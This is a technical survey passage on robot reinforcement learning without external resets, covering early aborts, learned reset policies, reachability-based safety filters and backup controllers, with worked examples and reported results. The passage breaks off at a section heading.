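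A robot that learns its own way back could also save labour. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues argue in *Leave no Trace* (2017) that waiting for external resets holds robot learning back more than slow data collection does.

Han, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Compound Multi-Step Controllers under Unknown Dynamics*, trained a sequence of forward and reset policies for a manipulation task with several steps. The Stanford lecture *RL for Robots* credits them and Eysenbach and colleagues with the basic recipe. The robot runs the forward policy for a fixed number of steps and updates it, then does the same with the reset policy, and repeats the cycle with few or no external resets. After training, the robot is deployed with only the forward policy, so it is no better at undoing its mistakes than if a person had reset every attempt.

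In Han and colleagues' method, the reset policy takes over once the forward policy has failed. By then it may be too late. If the mug a robot arm was handling is already on the floor, no reset policy can get it back.

### Turning back before the failure

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, Leave No Trace, tries to predict the failure and switch from a forward policy to a reset policy before it happens. The forward policy receives the usual task reward. The reset policy receives a reward that is high in states typical of the start, such as standing upright for a walking robot. During training, the learner also estimates a reset value Q_reset(s, a), the total reset reward to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the reset policy. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability of getting back.

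The robot checks the reset value before every action of the forward policy. If

Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min,

where Q_min is a threshold set by the user, the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes control at once. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort. The region that the robot may explore grows during training, because a better reset policy can get back from more places and the reset values there rise.

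The value can be read as the probability of getting back only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a return that is certain but takes 100 steps has a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so a threshold of 0.4 would rule it out as dangerous. In the paper's continuous tasks, the reset reward also accrues at every step and values run up to 100, so a threshold of 10 or 80 is not a percentage chance of getting back.

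Early aborts will miss some dangers, so the robot also needs a rule for calling a person. It cannot easily tell whether any policy could get it out of its present state. Leave No Trace therefore treats a state as irreversible when the reset policy has failed N times in a row, and requests an external reset. This rule flags every truly irreversible state, but it also flags states that a better reset policy could have left. A larger N prevents more unnecessary calls, but a robot that really is stuck wastes more time before anyone comes.

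### One abort at the edge of the table

Suppose the arm in the mug example now has a reset policy that pulls the mug inwards. If the probabilities at the edge are the same as before (0.6 for a return to the centre and 0.1 for a fall at each step), the chance that the mug eventually gets back to the centre is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86.

The forward policy now proposes a sideways push, because its target is farther along the edge. Half the time this push would leave the mug on the edge, and half the time it would knock it off. Its reset value is therefore

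Q_reset(edge, sideways push) = 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.43.

If Q_min is 0.6, the arm does not make the push, and the reset policy starts pulling the mug inwards. Six times out of seven, the mug reaches the centre and a new attempt begins. Otherwise the mug falls, the reset policy reaches for it N times without success, and the arm calls for help.

The arm would have made the push if Q_min had been 0.4. With Q_min at 0.9, the mug would probably never have reached the edge, because even a push that moves it there safely has a reset value of only 0.86. The threshold applies to each action separately, so, like δ in the planning methods, it does not cap the chance of losing the mug over a whole day of practice.

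### What the simulations found

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In a small grid world with squares the robot could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut external resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A second grid had two goals of equal value to the forward policy, one of which was absorbing, and the early aborts kept the robot out of that one.

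They compared the method with standard training on larger problems, including an arm pushing a puck that it could knock out of its workspace, and a running robot, the "cheetah", on a 14-metre cliff that it could jump off. The arm reached the same reward with half as many external resets, although it learned somewhat more slowly. The cheetah needed about a tenth as many and ended with a substantially higher reward. It did better because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom of a cliff, which is much the same reason that the cautious Mars rovers did better.

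These comparisons slightly overstate the benefit of aborting early. Standard training resets the scene even when nothing has gone wrong, so any method in which the robot restores the scene itself will save external resets. The experiments that changed only the abort threshold, Q_min, isolate its effect better. On the pushing task, raising Q_min to 80 cut external resets by a third with almost no loss of reward. Allowing the arm more attempts to reset itself before each external reset also helped. With one attempt, it needed 64% fewer external resets than standard training, and with four attempts the number fell by another factor of 2.5, while the reward dropped by less than a quarter. Each result is a median over at most five runs and excludes runs that failed to solve the task, which Eysenbach and colleagues report were rare.

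In one instructive experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues used a task in which the robot could not get stuck. A simulated robot had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and it earned a reward of 1 for every step that the ball was in the cup. It could return from any position to the start, where the ball hung below the cup. They trained one robot with only a forward policy and another with a forward policy and a reset policy, and gave neither any external resets. Once the first robot had the ball in the cup, it could earn the maximum reward by keeping it there, so it stopped practising the catch. It failed when it had to start with the ball hanging down. The second robot tipped the ball out after each attempt and learned to catch it reliably.

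An external reset therefore takes a robot out of good states as well as bad ones, so that it has to do the hard part of the task again. A robot without resets needs another way to leave good states, even if nothing in its world can break or fall.

Undoing a task can also be easier to learn than doing it. Eysenbach and colleagues used this in a peg insertion task by having the forward policy pull the peg out and the reset policy put it back. Training began with the peg in the hole. At first, early aborts stopped the forward policy almost immediately, so the reset policy had to move the peg only a short distance. As the reset policy improved, the aborts came later and the distance grew. After about a million steps, the robot no longer needed external resets. A robot that practised only insertion, starting from outside the hole, never succeeded.

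### Where should the robot return to?

A person who resets a scene usually puts it in the same starting state every time, but a reset policy does not have to. In *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022) proposed returning the robot to any of the states an expert passed through while demonstrating the task. Some of these states are close to the goal and easy to start from, while others are as hard as the original start. Theory suggests that a policy improves faster if it starts from states the best policy would visit, and a few demonstrations give a rough idea of which states those are.

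The MEDAL method trains a classifier C to give scores near 1 to states in the demonstrations and scores near 0 to states that the reset policy reaches. The reset policy receives a reward of −log(1 − C(s)), which is about 0.1 for a state scored 0.1 and 2.3 for a state scored 0.9. It therefore learns to reach states that the classifier cannot distinguish from those in the demonstrations.

Sharma, Ahmad and Finn compared this with other training methods on three simulated tasks. Every method except the one in the last row trained for several hundred thousand steps between external resets. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averages over five runs.

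| Training method | Mug to a coaster | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward policy only | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reset policy returns to the start | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Second policy seeks unfamiliar states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Reset policy follows a curriculum of starting points | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Reset policy returns to demonstrated states (MEDAL) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
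| External reset every few hundred steps | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Closing a door is like the ball-and-cup task, because the robot has to open the door before it can practise again. On the mug task, every method with a second policy did better than frequent external resets, probably because the forward policy had practised from more varied positions. Learned resets replaced external ones almost completely on the door and mug tasks, where it was easy to get back. They did much worse on the peg task, where a robot working alone can push the peg into places from which it is hard to retrieve. Even MEDAL reached only 0.40 on that task, with a standard error of 0.16, while frequent external resets gave a perfect score.

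In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a real arm. Their version, MEDAL++, works from camera images and also learns its task reward from the demonstrations. A person demonstrated each of four tasks 50 times and how to undo it 50 times. The arm then practised for 10 to 30 hours. A person reset the scene repeatedly in the first half hour, to give the arm some variety, and about once an hour after that. Episodic training, at its usual reset rates, would have required 300 to 1,500 resets over the same practice of about 300,000 steps.

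After practice, the arm succeeded 62% of the time at hanging a cloth on a hook, compared with 26% for a policy that only imitated the demonstrations. Success rose from 12% to 46% at covering a bowl with a cloth, and from 4% to 52% at inserting a soft toy peg. The arm also learned to try again after a missed grasp, whereas the imitating policy often continued its memorised movement with an empty gripper. On the fourth task, grasping a cube, all the demonstrations began from a narrow range of positions. From other positions, the imitating policy succeeded 8% of the time and MEDAL++ succeeded 82% of the time.

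These trials do not show how learned resets compare with human ones on a real robot, because Sharma and colleagues did not train a second arm with a person resetting every attempt. They found that the occasional human visits mattered even when nothing irreversible had happened, because the arm could get stuck in a state it could in principle have left.

### Tasks that reset one another

A single policy that undoes everything can be harder to learn than the task itself. A robot hand that drops an object while turning it in its palm has to find it, centre it, pick it up and flip it back into the palm before continuing. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (Gupta, Yu and colleagues, 2021) treats each of these steps as a task with its own reward and policy. A person writes a task graph that determines which task the robot practises next, given the current scene. If the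 hand drops the object, it practises centring, and if a pick-up fails, it goes back to centring and tries again. The earlier methods, with their forward and reset policies, are the special case of a graph with two tasks.

They tried this on a four-fingered hand mounted on an arm, with 22 motorised joints between them. After about 60 hours without human help, the hand could turn a three-pronged object to a required orientation with 70% success. It learned to insert a pipe into a fitting on the wall with over 60% success in about 25 hours. The hand mostly practised centring at first, then moved on to harder tasks as the easier ones became reliable. In simulated versions with a light bulb and a basketball, a single reset policy in the style of Leave No Trace never reached the later steps.

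The 60-hour run depended on a lot of preparation. A motion-capture system tracked the object, and the arm followed a programmed path during pick-ups. Gupta and colleagues had also designed the hand for long use, and it can run for more than 100 hours without breaking. A more fragile hand could have broken, leaving the robot in a state that no sequence of tasks could undo.

In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skills it is supposed to be learning, so it should work with the scene as it finds it. In their system, a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that interprets images and text, identifies which of eight known tasks are possible with the table as it is. The system then favours those at which the robot has recently done badly. Over five runs, the average success rate of a vision-language-action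 model with a learned correction rose from 55% to 71.9%.

In one six-hour run the robot made 456 attempts and needed a person's help 30 times. In 21 cases it had dropped an object in an awkward pose, in 7 the objects were hard to separate, and in 2 an object had left the robot's reach. A more skilful robot could have left most of these states by itself, which favours the view, since practice can in principle reduce the need for this kind of help. But the eight tasks suited the approach because they formed four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not carry over to tasks without such partners.

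### Which of these methods expect irreversible states?

Leave No Trace allows states that the robot cannot leave. It assumes only that the robot can get back from at least one state in which the task is complete, since otherwise every success would require an external reset. Most related methods make much stronger assumptions. Xie and colleagues list the methods of Han and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues among those that assume the whole environment is reversible, and name Leave No Trace as a notable exception.

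MEDAL kept the reset policy but dropped the early abort. It switches between policies after a fixed number of steps, regardless of what the forward policy is about to do, and has no rule for calling a person. This works while the mug stays on the table. In Xie and colleagues' versions of the mug and peg tasks, where the robot could permanently lose the object, MEDAL used only ten external resets and learned almost nothing.

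This is surprising in a line of research that began by trying to avoid such states. The later researchers probably wanted mainly to let robots practise longer unattended, and on a well-arranged table the reset policy alone provides most of that. Their results are good evidence that robots can learn to undo ordinary mistakes, but they provide little evidence on whether learning can keep a robot away from mistakes it cannot undo. The case for that still depends on the early abort.

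### The first failures

The early abort depends on a reset value that the robot learns from its own visits, so the estimate is least reliable in places the robot has never been. Suppose the arm has pushed the mug to within three centimetres of the edge hundreds of times and has always got it back. A neural network trained on those pushes will assign them all a high reset value. Because the network tends to give similar actions similar values, it will probably also assign a high value to a slightly longer push that sends the mug over the edge. Nothing corrects this overestimate until the mug has fallen.

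Eysenbach and colleagues concede that the robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. Demonstrations do not remove this problem. Fifty examples of undoing a task give the reset policy a good start, but if the expert never drops the mug, the examples contain no data on what happens when it falls.

Learning also takes more than one or two accidents. Xie and colleagues used human labels to train a classifier to recognise irreversible states, but their method still needed 80 resets on the mug task and 124 on the peg task over roughly two to three million simulated steps. Leave No Trace needed considerably more on both.

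The best reply is to make the robot cautious where it lacks experience. Leave No Trace trains an ensemble, a set of networks that estimate the same reset value from different random starting points. The networks should agree in familiar states, where the same data has corrected them all, and are more likely to differ in unfamiliar ones. The user can choose among three rules for combining the estimates. An optimistic robot aborts only if every estimate is below Q_min, a realist robot aborts if the average is, and a pessimistic robot aborts if any estimate is.

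Suppose five networks estimate the chance of getting the mug back after a new push at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and Q_min is 0.4. The optimistic robot uses the highest estimate, 0.9, and the realist robot uses the average, 0.62. Both are above Q_min, so both robots make the push. The pessimistic robot uses the lowest estimate, 0.2, which is below Q_min, so it turns back.

This pessimism makes exploration harder. If one network wrongly gives a low value to a harmless push, the arm never makes that push and so never collects the data that would correct the mistake. In the grid world, only the optimistic robot explored efficiently. The realist and pessimistic robots failed to solve the task when Q_min was high, because almost everything new looked too risky to try.

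It is also unclear how much this caution improves safety. On the larger tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to the number of external resets or to the final reward. The pessimistic rule should have reduced resets if it protected the robot from traps it had never visited. Using several networks did matter, because a robot with a single network failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many resets. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that an ensemble helps mainly by making the estimates less biased in new states. But five networks trained on the same few hundred successful pushes may all predict that the next one will succeed, and then even the pessimistic rule allows it.

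As another precaution, Sharma, Ahmad and Finn suggest keeping the forward policy close to the demonstrated states when safety matters during training. The robot would then rely on the expert's judgement about where it is safe to go, much as the planning methods rely on an initial safe set. It would also lose most of its chance to discover anything the expert had not shown it.

How much the first failures matter depends on the damage they do. Leave No Trace treats every external reset as equally bad, although Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty. That would make a robot more careful with glass after it had broken some, but it would not make the robot less likely to break the first one.

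## The view that escape routes should be computed in advance

A robot that learns from its own failures finds out where the edge of a table is by knocking mugs off it. Control engineers usually try to work out such limits before the robot moves. For example, they can use a robot's speed and the strength of its brakes to calculate how early it must brake before a ledge, without driving it off.

A robot moving at speed v with a maximum deceleration of a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 m/s and 4 m/s², that is 4/8 = 0.5 m. If a ledge ahead is closer than this, the robot's state is irrecoverable. A safety filter can store this boundary, let the learner act freely on the safe side, and brake just before the robot would cross it.

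On this view, all exploration should happen inside such a boundary. Engineers can find the boundary from a model of the robot, or they can use a backup controller, a separate policy for returning the robot to safety, and test beforehand where it works.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Most robots are more complex than a vehicle braking in a straight line. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of differential equation it uses, is a general method for finding the irrecoverable states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys the method and its use in learning.

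The engineer first chooses a safety margin h(s), a number that is negative in unsafe states and positive elsewhere. For the ledge, h can be the remaining distance d to the edge, which turns negative past the edge.

The next step is to ask how well things could still go from each state. Suppose the robot acts as well as possible from now on, and record the smallest margin it ever has along the way. This is the value of the state:

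V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over future times of h(s_t).

For the robot near the ledge, the best policy is to brake fully. The margin is smallest when the robot comes to rest, so the value is V = d − v²/(2a). At 2 m/s and 0.8 m from the ledge, V is 0.3 m, so the robot can stop 30 cm short of the ledge. At the same speed and 0.4 m from the ledge, V is −0.1 m, so the robot would need another 10 cm of floor to stop.

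The states with a negative value form the backward reachable set, which contains the unsafe and the irrecoverable states. The remaining states make up the viability kernel. The name "backward" comes from the way a computer finds the set. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation for a robot that acts in discrete steps, where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a:

V(s) = min { h(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

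If the robot acts as well as it can, its worst margin from now on, V, is the smaller of its present margin, h, and the worst margin after the next step. The computer starts with V = h at every point of a grid and applies this rule repeatedly. The first pass marks the states from which failure is unavoidable within one step, the second adds those from which it is unavoidable within two, and so on until nothing changes. If wind or slipping can push the robot around, the engineer sets limits on the disturbance and calculates V for the worst disturbance within them.

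Suppose a filter checks the robot every tenth of a second, and the learner keeps commanding it to drive at the ledge at 2 m/s. When the robot is 0.8 m from the edge, another tenth of a second would leave it at 0.6 m with a value of 0.1, so the filter allows the command. The next step would leave it at 0.4 m with a value of −0.1, so the filter brakes at 0.6 m and the robot stops 10 cm from the edge. The robot has gained some experience of driving fast near a ledge without falling off.

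### The discounted version

A grid works well for the ledge because only two quantities matter, distance and speed. Since grids grow exponentially with the number of quantities, practical uses of the method have been limited to about six quantities, according to Ganai and colleagues. For larger systems, a neural network could learn V from recorded or simulated steps, the way reinforcement learning normally estimates future reward.

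The equation above is unsuitable for this because it has too many solutions. If no margin is ever below −5, then V = −6 in every state satisfies the equation, even though it would make every state irrecoverable. A learner that updates its estimates from its own earlier estimates could settle on such a solution.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the false solutions by adding a discount:

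V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min { h(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

As with discounted rewards, discounting here treats the run as if it ended at each step with probability 1 − γ, so distant dangers count for less. It also makes each update shrink the gap between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so there is only one solution and repeated updates converge to it. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

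The discount also moves the boundary. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 for k steps and then, whatever it does, falls to a margin of −1. Its discounted value is 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.9 and the fall ten steps away, the value is +0.30, so a filter that checks only the sign would pass the state as safe. The value turns negative only six steps before the fall. With γ = 0.99, it turns negative 68 steps before, which is why the usual practice is to raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted equation that does not move the boundary, and its numerical results agree closely with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

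### Getting home by a deadline

A filter that only avoids unsafe states can still let a robot get stuck in a safe one. It may also fail to end a violation. If a gripper is over its force limit, the smallest future margin can be no better than the present one, so getting back under the limit does not improve V. Ganai and colleagues list this among the method's open problems.

Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025), in *Back to Base*, built a filter that also brings the robot home by a set time. Its main purpose is to allow reinforcement learning without anyone there to reset the robot. One of their examples is a drone that must reach its dock before its battery runs out.

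Their value function combines two margins. The first, g(x), is negative in unsafe states. The second, ℓ(x), is zero or more in the target region, such as the dock, and negative outside it. Time t runs from some negative number up to the deadline at 0. At the deadline, the robot has to be home and safe, so the value is

V(x, 0) = min { ℓ(x), g(x) }.

The computer then works backwards from the deadline. Written in discrete steps of length Δ, where x′ is the next state, the rule is

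V(x, t) = min { g(x), max_u min_d V(x′, t + Δ) },

where u is the robot's control and d is the disturbance. If V(x, t) is at least 0, the robot can be in the target region at the deadline and avoid every unsafe state on the way, even under the worst disturbance within the limits. If V is negative, it has no such guarantee.

For example, a rover with a top speed of 1 m/s on an open floor needs at least 40 seconds to reach a dock 40 m away. If it has 45 seconds left, it has five seconds to spare and may keep exploring. The region of permitted states shrinks towards the dock as the remaining time decreases. If the rover is still 40 m away after five seconds, it must drive straight back.

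The usual Hamilton-Jacobi controller would take the rover home as fast as possible from the start, leaving no time for learning. The filter in *Back to Base* changes the learner's control u_learner as little as it can. Many times a second, it looks for the control u that

minimises ‖u − u_learner‖², subject to dV/dt ≥ −α(V),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and the condition must hold under the worst disturbance. The value may fall quickly while it is high, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. For many robots this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly enough for real-time control.

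Filters of this form, known as control barrier functions, normally require a smooth function, and V has kinks. Begzadić and colleagues proved that V works anyway and that the filter can find a permitted control at almost every state and time from which a safe return is possible. They also showed that if the robot can wait safely in the target region, as it usually can at a charging dock, being home at the deadline is equivalent to getting home at some point before it.

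They tested the filter on a simulated cart with a pole hanging from it. The learner had to swing the pole upright by moving the cart. Positions near the ends of the track were unsafe, as was a range of pole angles on one side, so the pole could swing up safely in only one direction. By the end of each 15-second episode, the cart had to be in a narrow strip left of the centre and almost at rest. This was difficult because the simulated pole had no friction, so the robot itself had to take the energy out of the swing.

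Without a filter, 99.4% of training runs entered an unsafe region. This figure exaggerates the filter's benefit, because nothing happened in the simulator when the cart or pole entered an unsafe region, so the unfiltered learner had no reason to avoid them. A filter that only avoided unsafe states is a fairer comparison. It cut unsafe runs to 0.56%, but the cart and pole ended episodes in widely varying states. With the full filter, 0.07% of runs were unsafe, and the cart reliably finished in or close to the target region. In a further version, each episode started where the last one had ended, without a reset, and no run was unsafe. The reward over the first ten seconds was similar for all four methods, so the filter did little to hinder the learner.

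This is the most direct answer in this line of work to the problem of resets, since one calculation gives the robot both safety and a way to reset. But the cart has only four state variables, and Begzadić and colleagues leave larger systems and partly unknown ones to future work. A policy trained with the filter may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, and they acknowledge that it needs the filter in deployment too, although they think other training methods could remove this dependence.

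### Using a backup controller

Engineers often lack a model good enough for this calculation but have a backup controller that can catch a stumbling robot. They can count a state as safe if the backup controller can rescue the robot from it. This test is stricter than necessary, because a better controller might succeed where the backup fails, but it doesn't require finding the best possible policy.

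Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, developed an early version for robots that learn from images, with a recovery policy that is itself learned. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when trouble is likely. A risk critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation, decides which of them acts. If c is 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere, the risk satisfies

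Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E [ Q_risk(s′, a′) ],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the task policy proposes an action with a risk above a threshold ε_risk, the recovery policy acts instead and tries to bring the risk down.

The design resembles the early abort with a learned reset policy, but the recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state. A walking robot that stumbles 20 m down a corridor can regain its balance and continue from there instead of returning to the start. However, the critic rates an irreversible state as harmless unless somebody has marked it as a violation.

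Recovery RL also differs in training the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the robot starts its task. People can collect these violations under supervision, so some mugs still break, but the engineers choose which ones and when. On six simulated tasks, the method traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times more efficient.

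Handing control to a recovery policy complicates the task policy's learning. In Recovery RL, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had produced the outcome of the recovery policy's action. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) accepts this for the algorithm that Recovery RL used, but shows that it gives the wrong gradient in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training walking robots, because PPO assumes that the policy it is improving chose every action in the data. *SafeExplorer* corrects this by keeping the rewards from the whole run but adjusting the task policy only for actions it chose itself. This gives the right gradient because changing the task policy does not change what the recovery controller would do in a given state.

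In SafeExplorer, the recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a region around its upright pose. The region starts small and grows during training. The task policy also imitates the controller's actions, but only those from successful rescues. Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a running "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a model of the Go1, a commercial robot dog. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The last column also includes the falls from training the recovery controller and attributes all of them to a single run.

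| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with the controller's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The fourth column applies to a laboratory that already has a recovery controller, and the fifth to one that has to train it by letting a robot fall. Reusing the controller for several tasks would mean fewer training falls per task. The method also matched or beat PPO's reward. But 830 falls would be far too many for most real robots, and Daneshmand and colleagues do not present the method as ready for hardware.

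The method depends heavily on the quality of the backup. On the ant, 8.7% of rescue attempts ended in a fall. SafeExplorer, which imitates only successful rescues, reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions without that restriction each reached it in at most two. With recovery switched off after training, its ant fell about a tenth as often as one trained with plain PPO, so it had learned to keep its own balance. But a two-legged walker with poor recovery controllers fell about three times as often as with PPO and failed to learn the task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a controller prevents a fall before relying on it in training, which is sensible for any backup, including a person with an emergency stop.

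### What if the floor is slippery?

The most serious objection is that a computed boundary is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. Suppose the floor near the ledge is wet, so the brakes slow the robot at 2 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The stopping distance from 2 m/s is then 4/4 = 1 m. At that speed, positions between 0.5 m and 1 m from the ledge are irrecoverable, but the filter classifies them as safe. In the earlier example, the filter would brake at 0.6 m and the robot would slide over the edge at about 1.3 m/s.

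This error is worse than a learner's ordinary mistake because the filter has labelled the unsafe state safe. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, warn that safe sets computed offline can become dangerous when the robot's real behaviour differs from the model. They propose starting with a cautious safe set and updating it as the robot learns how it moves. The robot near the ledge could at first assume braking of 2 m/s² and keep 1 m away. After braking a few times in the middle of the room and measuring 4 m/s², it could reduce that distance to 0.5 m. This works as long as the floor by the ledge is similar.

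In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), the filter intervenes not only when the robot nears the boundary but also when new observations reduce confidence in the model. A quadrotor learned to fly under this filter without crashing, although the safety calculation treated it as a single moving point. It also retreated safely from a strong disturbance that the experimenters introduced during a flight. A crude model can therefore be enough if its limits on the disturbance are wide and the filter detects when they no longer hold.

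Two recent methods are designed to keep the guarantee while the robot is still learning how it moves. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or old data. This policy takes over whenever the learner's next action looks too risky.

SOOPER measures safety as a cost with a budget for each episode. The robot keeps a set of plausible models of its dynamics and estimates the cost the prior policy would incur from here on, adding a penalty wherever the models are uncertain. It adds this estimate to the cost already incurred. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 4. If the pessimistic estimate after the learner's action is 5, the total is 9 and the action goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the prior policy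 takes control.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the dynamics change smoothly at a known maximum rate and have a known limit on their complexity, and that the prior policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start. Such a filter would handle the wet floor if the initial set of models included weak brakes, but not if the designers had assumed that the brakes could always decelerate the robot at 4 m/s².

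The hardware experiment used a small remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs on the real car, the reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and the cost stayed within the budget throughout.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests each new policy on many sampled versions of the robot's dynamics before the robot runs it. The policy must keep the expected cost within a slightly reduced budget in every sample. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the robot's true dynamics, and the reduced budget allows for the remaining difference. The paper proves that every policy the robot runs is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ, under assumptions much like SOOPER's.

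The proof's main weakness is the number of samples it requires. If a random sample is close to the truth with probability p, the method needs about log δ / log(1 − p) samples, and p shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities the model predicts. If a sample has an independent 50% chance of being close on each quantity, then for δ = 0.05 the method needs about 190 samples for six quantities and about 10¹⁴ for 45. The race car in Vignola and colleagues' hardware test had an observation of 45 numbers. For that test they used a set of neural networks instead, and they say that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

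In three training runs that started from recorded drives, the car improved on its initial policy while staying within the safety limit. Costs during training were higher when the constraint applied only to the networks' average prediction instead of to each network's prediction. In simulation, the average-only version broke the safety limit on both tasks. This is good evidence for planning against several possible worlds, even with fewer samples than the theorem requires.

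"Safe" has a weaker meaning in these results than at the ledge, because both methods limit the expected cost of an episode. If a collision costs 10 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten meets the constraint. In the second race-car experiment, the cost was the energy lost in collisions with the obstacle, a reasonable measure for a toy car and tyres. A humanoid on a staircase would need a limit that applies to each fall rather than to the average. Both papers name this kind of constraint as future work, along with learning without resets, since their robots still return to a starting state after every episode.

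### What if the robot has 37 joints?

The standard way to reduce the computation is to learn the value instead of calculating it on a grid. This makes the method feasible for large robots, but it gives an estimate instead of a guarantee. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how good such estimates are on a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained a network to predict whether the robot, following its existing policy, would later lose its balance or collide with something.

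Learning with Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation worked poorly here. It classified 49% of the doomed states as safe when the simulated robot walked on flat ground, and about 60% on rough ground or with obstacles. Chen and colleagues attribute this to each update passing information about a fall back by only one step. Their own method takes the worst margin over a random number of future steps, averaging 100 before truncation. It classified 0.2% of doomed states as safe on flat ground and about 6% in the two harder settings.

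They then tested the network on a real humanoid while pushing the robot or throwing balls at it. The network missed 20% of doomed states in the balance test and 31% in the collision test. Its warnings usually came late rather than never, and on average they covered 81% and 74% of the longest possible warning time, respectively. A comparison network trained on the full outcome of every simulated run missed 20% and 23% of doomed states. Much of the error therefore probably comes from differences between the simulator and the robot, which a better learning rule would not remove.

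In these results, the objections about model error and computation reinforce each other. A network needs many examples of failure to learn where the boundary lies, so engineers train it in a simulator, where falls do no damage, and its answer is only as accurate as the simulator. An exact calculation avoids the learning error but requires a model with very few variables, which leaves out most of the robot. The quadrotor shows that exact calculation can work when those variables are chosen well. It is less clear which variables to choose for a humanoid carrying a tray through a kitchen.

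### Filters that forbid too much

A filter that plans for the worst disturbance restricts the robot as if the wind always blew at full strength from the worst direction. Ganai and colleagues note that this can make the robot far too cautious. Recovery RL instead estimates the probability of a violation and lets the user choose how much risk to accept. This weakens the guarantee but lets the robot do tasks that a worst-case filter might block, such as crossing a windy yard.

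A better reply is that the robot should become less cautious as it learns. In SOOPER, the penalty for uncertainty falls with every episode, so the prior policy takes over less often. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. They achieve this partly by rewarding the robot for visiting places where its models are uncertain. Vignola and colleagues instead require each episode to provide a minimum amount of new information, but this requirement has no effect when the robot's best policy already provides enough.

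Some of the robot's caution remains however much it learns. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal performance covers only policies that the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. For example, a robot car might face a gap that it can jump at 5 m/s. The car is safe if it stops before the gap or jumps at that speed, but it falls in at every speed in between. A robot that changes its behaviour gradually and stays safe throughout will never discover the jump, even though an engineer with a good model could calculate it in a minute.

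Like the planning methods that certify states before the robot visits them, these filters cover only the dangers that somebody has foreseen. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that computing safety in advance is generally an ill-posed problem without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the world works.

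## The view that an unaided learner cannot explore safely

Every method so far starts the robot with something it did not learn by itself, such as a first safe state, a model of its brakes or a person who picks up the mug. On this view, the robot needs such help because a learner with no prior knowledge, no resets and nobody to ask cannot be sure of exploring safely, whatever its algorithm. Researchers who hold this view therefore give the robot a mentor and try to prove how little help it needs.

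### Heaven or Hell

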